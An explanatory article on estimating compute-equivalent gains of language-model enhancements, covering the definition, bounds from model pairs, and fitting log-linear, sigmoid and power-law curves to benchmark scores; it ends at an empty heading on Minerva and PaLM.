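# Estimating compute-equivalent gains from benchmark scores across model sizes

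## What is a compute-equivalent gain?

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much a technique improves a language model, expressed as a multiple of the model's training compute. For example, if reasoning step by step before answering gives a model a score that it would otherwise need five times as much training compute to reach, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure to compare techniques that other researchers had tested on different tasks.

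### Compute, scores and model families

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Developers set most of these values in one long training run, pretraining, during which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in that run. A standard approximation is

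C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 covers roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Davidson and colleagues apply the rule to OPT-66B, a model from Meta with 66 billion parameters. Its training ran for 140,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which makes 280 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (66 × 10⁹) × (280 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The approximation assumes dense layers, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, point out. Networks that send each token through only some of their parameters need a different count.

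Pretraining compute excludes everything done to the model afterwards, above all reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. The omission mattered little when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Training models to reason can now use a significant amount of compute, but a compute-equivalent gain still counts only pretraining compute.

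The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training is compute-optimal when the split between parameters and tokens gives the best result for the compute used. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that most of any increase in compute go into parameters, so that ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. OPT-66B was trained on about four tokens per parameter. Under the newer rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 30 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates that following the older advice wasted less than a factor of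 ten in compute over much of the range that developers now use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. GSM8K, for instance, consists of math word problems. A model family is a set of models trained with the same recipe and the same kind of data but different amounts of compute. Google's PaLM family includes models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. All three were trained on 780 billion tokens, so the largest took about nine times as much compute as the middle one.

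An enhancement is a technique that raises a model's score after pretraining. Davidson and colleagues cover a wide range of them:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator
- prompting, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning
- scaffolding, meaning programs that pass work between several copies of a model
- methods for choosing among many candidate answers
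- fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, on better data

The pretrained model without the enhancement is the base model, and the same model with it is the enhanced model.

Graphs of score against compute almost always put compute on a logarithmic scale, partly because models differ so widely in compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the open model GPT-J took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, more than a thousand times as much. On an ordinary axis, every small model would be crowded against the left edge. Scores also tend to respond more to multiplying compute than to adding a fixed amount. An extra 10²² FLOP is a large change for GPT-J but a negligible one for GPT-4. Finally, equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so a fivefold difference in compute has the same width anywhere on the graph, and a compute-equivalent gain can be seen as a horizontal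 distance.

### From points to compute

Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit for comparing improvements measured in different ways. A 10% improvement on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, cannot be directly compared with a 10% improvement on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, or with a 10% fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Even when two benchmarks both report percentages, five points on one may represent a larger advance than five points on the other. Training compute was a natural choice because research on scaling had already found a strong relationship between compute and general capability.

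*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes another approach, using a statistical model to place benchmark difficulties and model capabilities on one numerical scale without assuming anything about how capability depends on compute. For someone who does not know the scale, the resulting numbers are harder to interpret than "as good as five times more pretraining", which has a fairly direct meaning.

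The definition has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement. Its training should be compute-optimal, so that C is the least compute that reaches p.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained optimally with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which an optimally trained model without the enhancement would reach p*.
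4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

On a graph of score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, the scores of the unenhanced models form a rising baseline curve, and the enhanced model lies above it. A horizontal line drawn to the right from the enhanced model meets the baseline curve at C′, the equivalent compute. The length of that line gives the gain.

Step 3 is the main difficulty, because usually nobody has trained the unenhanced model it requires, so researchers have to fit a curve to existing models. Sometimes a comparison with a larger model from the same family is enough. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM by more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters did, so the gain is above roughly 9.

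C and C′ are both pretraining compute, so the ratio does not count the compute used to run the model. Davidson and colleagues report that separately. They estimate that chain-of-thought prompting multiplies the compute needed for each answer by up to 10, and that a mathematics technique in which a second model rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best multiplies it by 200.

The gain is also specific to a benchmark and a model family. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that Meta researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, has a gain above 20 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Its gain on translation is about 1, meaning no improvement, even though its tools included a translation system. Extra pretraining tends to improve performance on many kinds of tasks, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean the enhanced model is as useful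 overall as one with five times the compute.

### Intrinsic performance

The idea of converting performance into compute is slightly older. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, used it for agents that learn to play games by trial and error. One of their games was StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter that gives one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The score therefore rises unevenly with training compute, mostly because of how the game awards points.

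To fix this, they replaced the score with compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size, within a given family, to the same average score. Suppose a model in the family needs at least 10¹⁵ FLOP of training to average 10 points in StarPilot. Every agent that averages 10 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, however it was trained. With this measure, the learning curves became regular, and intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play.

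Davidson and colleagues note that their gain is the ratio of the enhanced model's intrinsic performance, C′, to the base model's, C, both measured in the unenhanced family.

Zheng and colleagues observe that intrinsic performance cannot, by definition, show how well an agent will perform at a given compute budget, because for the most efficient models it always equals the budget. They switched to a variant of the Elo rating from chess, computed from simulated contests between agents, and found that it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Converting benchmark scores to compute-equivalent gains likewise loses information about how much the scores rose. A gain of 5 could correspond to a rise of two points or twenty, depending on how steep the baseline curve is.

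Researchers also use this construction with measures other than benchmark scores. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies it to a model's loss, its error at predicting text, and uses training steps instead of FLOP. The paper's "compute ratio" is the number of steps at which a baseline's fitted curve reaches a variant's loss, divided by the number at which the same curve reaches the baseline's own loss.

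### Extra compute or saved compute

Davidson and colleagues define the gain as the extra compute that an unenhanced model needs to match an enhanced one. They acknowledge that it could equally well be defined as the compute that an enhanced model saves while matching the base model's score. A small example with invented scores shows when the choice between them matters.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | No enhancement | With enhancement A | With enhancement B |
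| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 10²³ | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 70 | 80 |

This example assumes straight lines between the points on a logarithmic axis. The base model with 10²³ FLOP scores 50, and either enhancement raises its score to 60. An unenhanced model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to score 60, so the extra-compute gain is 10 in both cases.

With enhancement A, a model needs only 10²² FLOP to score 50, which again reduces the compute by a factor of 10. With B, the line reaches 50 halfway between 10²² and 10²³ on the logarithmic axis, so the model needs about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, a reduction by a factor of only 3.2.

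Suppose both score curves are straight lines, with the unenhanced line rising by b points and the enhanced line by e points per tenfold increase in compute. If the enhancement adds g points at the compute in question, the extra-compute gain is 10^(g/b) and the saving is 10^(g/e), so the two are equal only if b = e. Both are horizontal distances between the same two curves, the first measured at the enhanced model's score and the second at the base model's. They are equal at every scale only if the curves are a constant horizontal distance apart.

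Real enhancements often fail that condition. For example, chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more. Davidson and colleagues' four steps use the extra-compute version, which is also what "compute-equivalent gain" usually means.

### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute. For a method A and an improved method A′, they define f(C) as the number for which a model trained with A′ on compute C/f(C) matches a model trained with A on compute C. The C in f(C) is the baseline model's compute, not the improved model's.

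For enhancement A in the table, f(C) is 10 at every level of compute. For enhancement B, it is √(C/10²²), which equals 1 at 10²² FLOP, 3.2 at 10²³ and 10 at 10²⁴. The saving relative to a base model with compute C is f(C), and the extra-compute gain is f(C′), where C′ is the equivalent compute.

Their own curves show that f can vary a good deal in practice, although the curves compare ways of pretraining rather than enhancements in the sense above. The researchers trained small Transformers, the design used in today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. Both figures exclude the part of the loss that no model can remove. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with several early design choices restored improved at nearly the same rate,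 so a single number describes the difference between them fairly well.

When f does vary, the gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up figures. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 3. If the company had used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, matching the result with the old ones would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5.

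Gundlach and colleagues' appendix covers two edge cases. In the first case, no amount of compute takes the baseline past some level of performance, and f is undefined beyond that level. Similarly, no bare language model can do tasks that require running code or browsing the web, so Davidson and colleagues give no gain for many agent programs. In the second case, f is constant, so any level of performance that both methods reach gives the same gain, and one measurement is enough.

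### Who uses these numbers

Forecasters use compute-equivalent gains to measure better methods and bigger training runs on the same scale. They multiply actual training compute by the gain to get "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains at length. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes a similar multiplier in its model of how long a task AI agents can complete. The gains also matter for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most gains appear only as compute grows, a cap would slow progress more than earlier estimates implied.

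Compute-equivalent gains matter for safety evaluations because a model may become more dangerous after its developer has tested it, even with no new pretraining. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer for later enhancements by starting protective measures below the capability level they consider dangerous. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate, since anyone who holds an openly released or stolen model can keep enhancing it. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that the question needed new experiments.

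## How is the equivalent compute read off a curve?

The published scores that Davidson and colleagues used rarely include an unenhanced model that exactly matches the enhanced one. An appendix to their paper explains how to work with the models each source paper covers.

### The procedure

1. Pick a paper that tests the enhancement, and find the benchmarks on which it gives scores both with and without it. Leave out benchmarks that a language model grades, and benchmarks of fairness or safety, which have less to do with capability.
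2. For each benchmark, list the enhanced and unenhanced models with their scores and pretraining compute.
3. Look for pairs made up of an enhanced model and an unenhanced model with more compute. If possible, the enhanced model should have the higher score, and the two should differ only in size, amount of training data and the enhancement.
4. If a pair meets all these conditions, divide the larger model's compute by the smaller one's. The gain is at least that ratio.
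5. If the enhanced model falls slightly short of the larger one, use the ratio as a rough estimate. "Slightly" means small compared with how much scores vary across the family.
6. If it falls well short, and there are scores for unenhanced models of at least three sizes, fit a curve to them and calculate the gain from the curve.
7. Keep the highest gain for the benchmark, and note anything that could bias it.

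Step 7 makes sense for bounds, even though it looks like cherry-picking. If the gain is the same at every scale, each valid pair gives a lower bound on it, and the highest bound is the tightest. If the gain varies with scale, the rule selects the scale at which the enhancement appeared to help most. Davidson and colleagues also made some exceptions. When a paper had several unenhanced baselines, they used the strongest, which lowers the estimated gain. When they wanted the effect of one enhancement, they discarded pairs in which the smaller model also had other enhancements.

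A bound from step 4 is always above 1 because the unenhanced model in each pair has more compute. An enhancement that has no effect or does harm therefore produces no pairs, rather than a low bound.

### Bounds from pairs of models

In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes several solved examples of the task. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored higher with solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did without them. OpenAI trained every model in the family on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters:

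175 / 6.7 ≈ 26.

The gain is therefore above 26. The only assumption needed about the baseline curve is that it rises with compute. The enhanced model scores higher than the 175-billion-parameter model, so a rising curve can reach the enhanced model's score only at a larger amount of compute.

If the models were trained on different amounts of text, the compute ratio depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. For example, a 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, solved 7.5% of problems with six improvements to its fine-tuning and answer selection, while a 1-billion-parameter version without them solved 6.7%. The larger version had 3.9 times as many parameters and was trained on 1.7 times as many tokens, so it took about 6.5 times the compute to train.

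A bound doesn't reflect how much the smaller model won by. The SuperGLUE bound would be 26 whether the margin was a tenth of a point or twenty points. A bound also depends heavily on which model sizes the developer trained. On PhysicalQA, a test of physical common sense, and CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with several examples beat a 13-billion-parameter model that had one example or none. Davidson and colleagues put the gain there at about 2, which is 13/6.7. GPT-3 has no size between 13 and 175 billion, so the real gain on these two benchmarks could be anywhere from about 2 to about 26.

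The estimate is worse for the largest model in a family, because there is no bigger model to compare it with and so no bound above 1. This is a problem because people usually care about the largest models, and few-shot prompting helped the larger GPT-3 models more than the smaller ones.

The bound of 26 holds for GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it, but may be too high for the compute-optimal models in the formal definition. OpenAI trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model on about 45 tokens per parameter and the 175-billion-parameter model on fewer than two. A model with a better balance between parameters and training text could have matched the larger model's score with less compute.

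Comparing a pair of models can also give an upper bound on the gain. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM models on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific papers. On GSM8K, and on the science and mathematics part of the knowledge test MMLU, Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored slightly below PaLM with 540 billion, so the gain was below 9. On the harder MATH benchmark, even the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the gain was above 67.

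Estimates from rough matches are less reliable, sometimes more because the compute figures are uncertain than because the scores are. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers trained on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues did not know ChatGPT's training compute, so they assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, which gave a gain of about 10.

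### Inverting a fitted curve

A fitted baseline curve is a function f that gives the expected score at each level of compute. Its inverse, f⁻¹, gives the compute at which the curve reaches a particular score. If an enhanced model with pretraining compute C scores p*, then

gain = f⁻¹(p*) / C.

The simplest choice is a log-linear fit, f(C) = a + b log₁₀ C, where the slope b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Setting f(C′) = p* and solving for the equivalent compute gives

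log₁₀ C′ = (p* − a) / b.

If the base model's score p lies on the same line, then log₁₀ C = (p − a) / b. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes a:

log₁₀(gain) = (p* − p) / b.

The logarithm of the gain is therefore the rise in score divided by the slope. With a slope of 10, doubling the rise from 10 points to 20 increases the gain from 10 to 100. If the slope comes from two models whose compute differs by a factor R and whose scores differ by s points, the formula becomes

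gain = R^((p* − p)/s).

Davidson and colleagues applied this version to an experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which a verifier model picks the best of many candidate solutions to each MATH problem. The verifier is trained either on whether each solution is right as a whole (outcome supervision) or on whether each step is right (process supervision). Lightman and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4 and again with small models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute.

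With outcome supervision, the small models solved about 52% of the problems and the large ones 72%, so 200 times more compute added 20 points. Process supervision added 8 points to the small models. The gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.3,

which Davidson and colleagues give as about 8. The same calculation in terms of slope starts from log₁₀ 200 ≈ 2.3. The slope is 20/2.3 ≈ 8.7 points per tenfold increase, and 10^(8/8.7) is again about 8.3. The enhanced score of 60% lies between the two baseline scores, so at least the estimate does not leave the measured range.

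This estimate is still uncertain. It uses only two model sizes, while the procedure requires three. A straight line fits any two points, so the scores can't show whether the relationship is log-linear. The two baselines also differ in more than compute. Lightman and colleagues trained the large outcome-supervised verifier on 100 solutions per problem, labelled by automatically checking the final answers. They trained the best small one on up to 200 solutions per problem, labelled by the large process-supervised verifier. Those labels worked noticeably better because they could mark a solution as wrong when it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A large verifier trained with equally good labels might have scored above 72%. If it had reached 76%, for example, the same 8 points would have corresponded to a compute factor of 200^(8/24), or about 5.8.

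The formula needs only a slope, so a researcher can borrow it from another experiment, as Davidson and colleagues did for an agent program called LATS.

The method also works with a model's loss, and here it is part of current practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company decided which changes to make to the pretraining recipe of its open model Beam. Engineers trained the existing recipe at several sizes and fitted the curve L(C) = c + kC^(−α), where L is the loss on text held out from training and c is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. Solving for compute, a changed recipe that reaches loss L with compute C has a gain of

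(1/C) × (k / (L − c))^(1/α).

Reflection AI treated differences of less than 5% as noise. Nobody could claim that precision for the estimates above, which come from published benchmark scores. Reflection AI had the advantage of training both versions itself, at matching sizes and with a fixed number of training tokens per active parameter (one that is used to process a given token).

### One curve or the two nearest models

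One can fit a single curve to all the unenhanced models or interpolate between the two whose scores lie on either side of the enhanced score. The table below shows an invented family of four models. The last column gives each model's score on the best-fitting straight line, which has a slope of 10.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Measured score | Score on the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 19 | 20 |
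| 10²² | 33 | 30 |
| 10²³ | 37 | 40 |
| 10²⁴ | 51 | 50 |

Suppose an enhancement raises the score of the 10²³ model from 37 to 45. The fitted line reaches 45 at 10^23.5, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain is 3.2. The nearest measured scores are 37 and 51. Interpolating between them gives

log₁₀ C′ = 23 + (45 − 37)/(51 − 37) ≈ 23.57,

which is 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP and a gain of 3.7. The two methods disagree more about the 10²² model. If the enhancement raises its score from 33 to 41, the gain is 13 from the line and 19 from interpolation.

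Interpolation requires no assumption about the curve outside the gap between the two models, but an error in either model's score directly affects the result. A single curve fitted to the whole family averages out such errors, but it is wrong everywhere if its shape is wrong. The single curve is the better choice when there are many models and the trend is clearly regular, while interpolation is safer when the trend visibly bends and the individual scores are reliable. Interpolation is also an easy way to check a fitted curve, since a large disagreement between the two estimates means that the curve fits badly near the score that matters.

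In a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues drew a line through the scores of just two Anthropic models, with 52 and 175 billion parameters, and read off the gain for the smaller one. They assumed that both had been trained on the same number of tokens. On seven of eight benchmarks the gain was between 1.2 and 2, far less than they had found with PaLM. On the eighth, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, which makes the result meaningless.

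### Which compute to divide by

The derivation of the log-linear formula assumed that the base model lies on the fitted line. In the invented family, the 10²² model is 3 points above it and the 10²³ model 3 points below. There are then two possible denominators: the compute that the developer actually used to pretrain the base model, or the compute at which the line reaches the base model's score, f⁻¹(p). An enhancement that adds 8 points to each model gives these results:

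| Base model's compute | Score without and with the enhancement | Equivalent compute | Gain, dividing by actual compute | Gain, dividing by f⁻¹(p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 33, 41 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 13 | 6.3 |
| 10²³ | 37, 45 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 | 6.3 |

If an enhancement does nothing, the 10²² model still scores 33. The line reaches 33 at 2 × 10²² FLOP, so dividing by actual compute gives a gain of 2. The same calculation gives the 10²³ model a gain of 0.5. This method counts the base model's distance from the line as part of the gain. Dividing by f⁻¹(p) instead gives exactly 1 for both models.

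Whether to divide by f⁻¹(p) or by actual compute depends on why the base model is off the line. If the 10²² model is really better than its family's trend, perhaps because it trained on better data, the enhanced version inherits the advantage, and dividing by f⁻¹(p) rightly cancels it. But the distance might be chance. Suppose the 10²³ model's true score is 40 and it scored 37 through bad luck, while its enhanced score of 45 is accurate. The enhancement then adds only 5 points, so the true gain is 3.2. Dividing by actual compute gives this figure, whereas dividing by f⁻¹(p) gives 6.3. A single published score rarely shows which explanation is right, so it is best to give both gains when they are far apart.

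Most published estimates use actual compute as the denominator, in line with the definition. Davidson and colleagues do so in their general formula, as does Reflection AI, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* does so with an S-shaped curve. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* instead takes the denominator from the fitted curve. The researchers fitted one curve to several baseline runs, each from a different random starting point, because separate curves would have added their own fitting errors to the ratios. If the curve is interpolated and the base model is one of the measured points, both methods give the same denominator, because the curve passes through the base model's score at its actual compute.

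### Scores above every baseline model

Now suppose that an enhancement raises the 10²³ model's score to 65. The best unenhanced model, with 10²⁴ FLOP, scores only 51, so the gain must be above 10. The fitted line reaches 65 at 10^25.5 FLOP, which would make the gain about 320. But that is 32 times the compute of any model in the family, and no measurement shows that the line extends that far. The result to report is "above 10". If 320 is included, it should be given separately and labelled as an extrapolation.

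The two estimates can differ widely. For Minerva on MATH, comparing pairs of models gives a gain above 67, while a log-linear fit gives 1,700. Adding majority voting, in which the model answers each problem many times and submits its most common answer, raises the fitted gain to 1.2 million. Even for the smallest PaLM model, 1.2 million times the original training compute would be about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is the wrong model.

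Yet their summary table lists the gain from fine-tuning and majority voting as "> 2000" on two mathematics benchmarks. Comparing PaLM models could not establish that bound, because the largest took only about 67 times as much compute as the smallest. The figure is consistent with the fitted values, which are 2,400 on one benchmark and 1.2 million on the other, so it should be labeled as an extrapolation instead of being given a "greater than" sign.

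The form of the curve determines whether an extrapolated answer exists. Reflection AI's curve levels off at c, so a loss at or below c has no equivalent compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* deliberately omits such a floor, so its curve gives a finite number of training steps for any positive loss, including one lower than the baseline ever reached.

Even if the curve did continue, developers might be unable to carry out the training run it describes. Epoch AI points out that there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's (Grok 4 is a 2025 model from xAI). Developers could add synthetic text, but that would probably change the relationship between compute and score that the calculation depends on.

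## Which curve should be fitted to benchmark scores?

The log-linear fit that gave Minerva a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million on MATH assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, even beyond the measured scores. Two other curves fit the PaLM scores about as well but give gains of roughly 900 and 4,400. The estimates differ this much because Minerva scored far above even the largest PaLM model, so each curve has to be extrapolated. The choice of curve matters much less when the enhanced model's score lies between two measured scores.

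Researchers mainly use five kinds of curve:

| Curve | Score at a given compute | Compute at a given score | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-linear | Q = a + b log₁₀ C | C = 10^((Q − a)/b) | 2 |
| Sigmoid | Q = Q_min + (Q_max − Q_min)/(1 + (M/C)^b) | C = M × ((Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q))^(1/b) | 4, or 2 if the limits are fixed |
| Power law in log accuracy | −ln Q = A/C^α | C = (A/(−ln Q))^(1/α) | 2 |
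| Broken power law | Q = a + bC^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f) | numerical search | 6 |
| Two-stage | loss ℓ = c + kC^(−γ), then Q from ℓ | find ℓ from Q, then C = (k/(ℓ − c))^(1/γ) | 5 to 7 |

Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, C is pretraining compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The other letters are parameters of the fit.

### The line and two S-shaped curves

A straight line needs only two parameters and often works well in the middle of a benchmark's range, but it has no upper or lower limit. The line through PaLM's MATH scores falls to zero at about half the compute of the smallest PaLM model and reaches 100% only after compute grows by a factor of about 10²⁴. Real scores tend to start near chance, rise, and flatten near the top. A line fitted to the flat lower part is therefore too shallow and exaggerates the gain of an enhanced model that scores much higher. A line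 fitted to the steep middle understates gains near the top because it underestimates the compute needed for the last points.

The sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI used for reasoning models, has a floor, Q_min, and a ceiling, Q_max. M is the compute at which the score is halfway between them, and b sets the steepness. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.58 × b × (Q_max − Q_min), or 29 points if b is 0.5 and the limits are 0 and 100%. If the limits are known, the fit is simple, because

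ln((Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q)) = b ln C − b ln M

is a straight line in ln C. But the sigmoid is symmetrical: it flattens towards the ceiling exactly as it rose from the floor, and benchmarks have no obvious reason to behave that way.

The power law in log accuracy comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, first considered an ordinary power law in the score itself. They rejected it because such a curve always bends downward as compute grows, while scores on some benchmarks bend upward at first and downward later. Taking the logarithm of the score solves this with only two parameters. This curve also becomes a straight line after a transformation:

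ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C.

It is S-shaped but lopsided. It is steepest at a score of 1/e, about 37%, and approaches 100% slowly. If the base model's score p lies on the curve, the gain is

(ln p / ln p*)^(1/α).

The exponent α determines how fast gains grow. In the Apple experiments, it ranged from about 0.13 on WebQS, a test of factual questions, to 0.37 on GSM8K. Halving −ln Q therefore takes about 6 times as much compute on GSM8K and more than 200 times as much on WebQS. (The paper's table of coefficients appears to list e^(−α) and ln A under the headings "A" and "alpha".)

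### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The power law in log accuracy has a floor of zero, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescale multiple-choice scores:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random).

On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, they put Q_random at 0.53. A raw score of 76.5% becomes 0.5 after rescaling, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. One has to rescale the enhanced score in the same way to read the equivalent compute off the curve.

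They measured Q_random by training ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and averaging their scores. The result can differ from the score expected from random guessing. It was 0.215 on ARC-Challenge and 0.304 on SciQ, two science tests where most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. This is probably because even a nearly untrained model assigns more probability to some kinds of answer than to others.

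PaLM's results show how the correction can fail. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.0% on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The questions have four options, so the floor is 25% and the model's corrected score is −4%. A negative number has no logarithm, so neither S-shaped curve can be fitted to this model. That leaves two PaLM models, which scored 39.1% and 58.7%. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 53.9%, between the two. Drawing each curve through the two PaLM models gives a gain of 5.1 with the line, 5.5 with the sigmoid and 5.2 with the power law. The published log-linear gain is 5.

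### Tests on held-out models

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. For their main comparison they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, but they also give a formula for other ratios. They fitted each curve to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

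The power law was slightly more accurate on average than the broken power law, with an error of 2.0 percentage points compared with 2.5 (4.7% and 5.0% relative to the actual scores). Each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, and the power law had the lower average error mainly because its worst errors were smaller. On ARC-Easy, the easier version of ARC-Challenge, the power law missed by 1.9 points and the broken power law by 5.6. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the power law missed by 2.6 points and the broken power law by 0.4.

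The broken power law joins two power laws with a smooth bend. The exponent is −c₀ before the bend and −(c₀ + c₁) after it, while d sets the bend's location and f its width. This flexibility is useful when a trend changes direction, but the data must be sufficient to locate the change. For all twelve benchmarks, the Apple team's listed coefficients place the bend beyond the compute of the largest model they trained. The fitted curve for GSM8K levels off at 152%, and the one for LBPP, a programming test, grows without limit. These flaws matter little for predicting the next few models but would be a serious problem when estimating a gain of 100. The curve also has six parameters, which makes it useless for a family of three or four models.

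The two-stage route predicts loss from compute and then the score from loss. Meta used a version of it for its Llama 3 models. The second stage can be a line, Q = a + bℓ, or a sigmoid in the loss. With the three-parameter loss curve in the table above, that makes five parameters in total for the line and seven for a sigmoid with free limits. Krajewski and colleagues found that both versions predicted held-out scores less well:

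| Method | Average error on held-out models (points) | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law in log accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Broken power law | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The averages for the first two methods match those over only five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison probably doesn't cover the mathematics and programming tests. The Apple team attributes the larger errors to the second stage amplifying any mistake in the first. The broken power law fitted the training data most closely, but the simple power law predicted better. A close fit to the measured models is therefore weak evidence that a curve will extrapolate well.

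There is some evidence in favour of an intermediate step. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested training checkpoints from Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The checkpoints spanned about five orders of magnitude in compute, and the test used 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. One of their curves predicts the pass rate from the probability the model assigns to a written reference solution. Its parameters were stable even when it was fitted only to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. The parameters of a curve that used compute directly became stable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute.

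The two approaches still predicted the largest model about equally well. The reference-solution curve takes the probability as an input, so calculating a compute-equivalent gain would require a second curve relating that probability to compute. This two-stage method is usually impossible for estimates from published scores, because few papers report the necessary losses or probabilities for every model.

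All these tests measure vertical error, in points, but a compute-equivalent gain depends on horizontal error, in compute. A benchmark with a larger vertical error can have a smaller horizontal error. The Apple power law had its worst result on GSM8K, where it missed by 5.6 points. But its fitted curve there rises by about 28 points per tenfold increase in compute near the held-out models, so the error corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. On ARC-Easy the curve rises by only 8 points per tenfold increase, so an error of 1.9 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.7.

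### Minerva and PaLM

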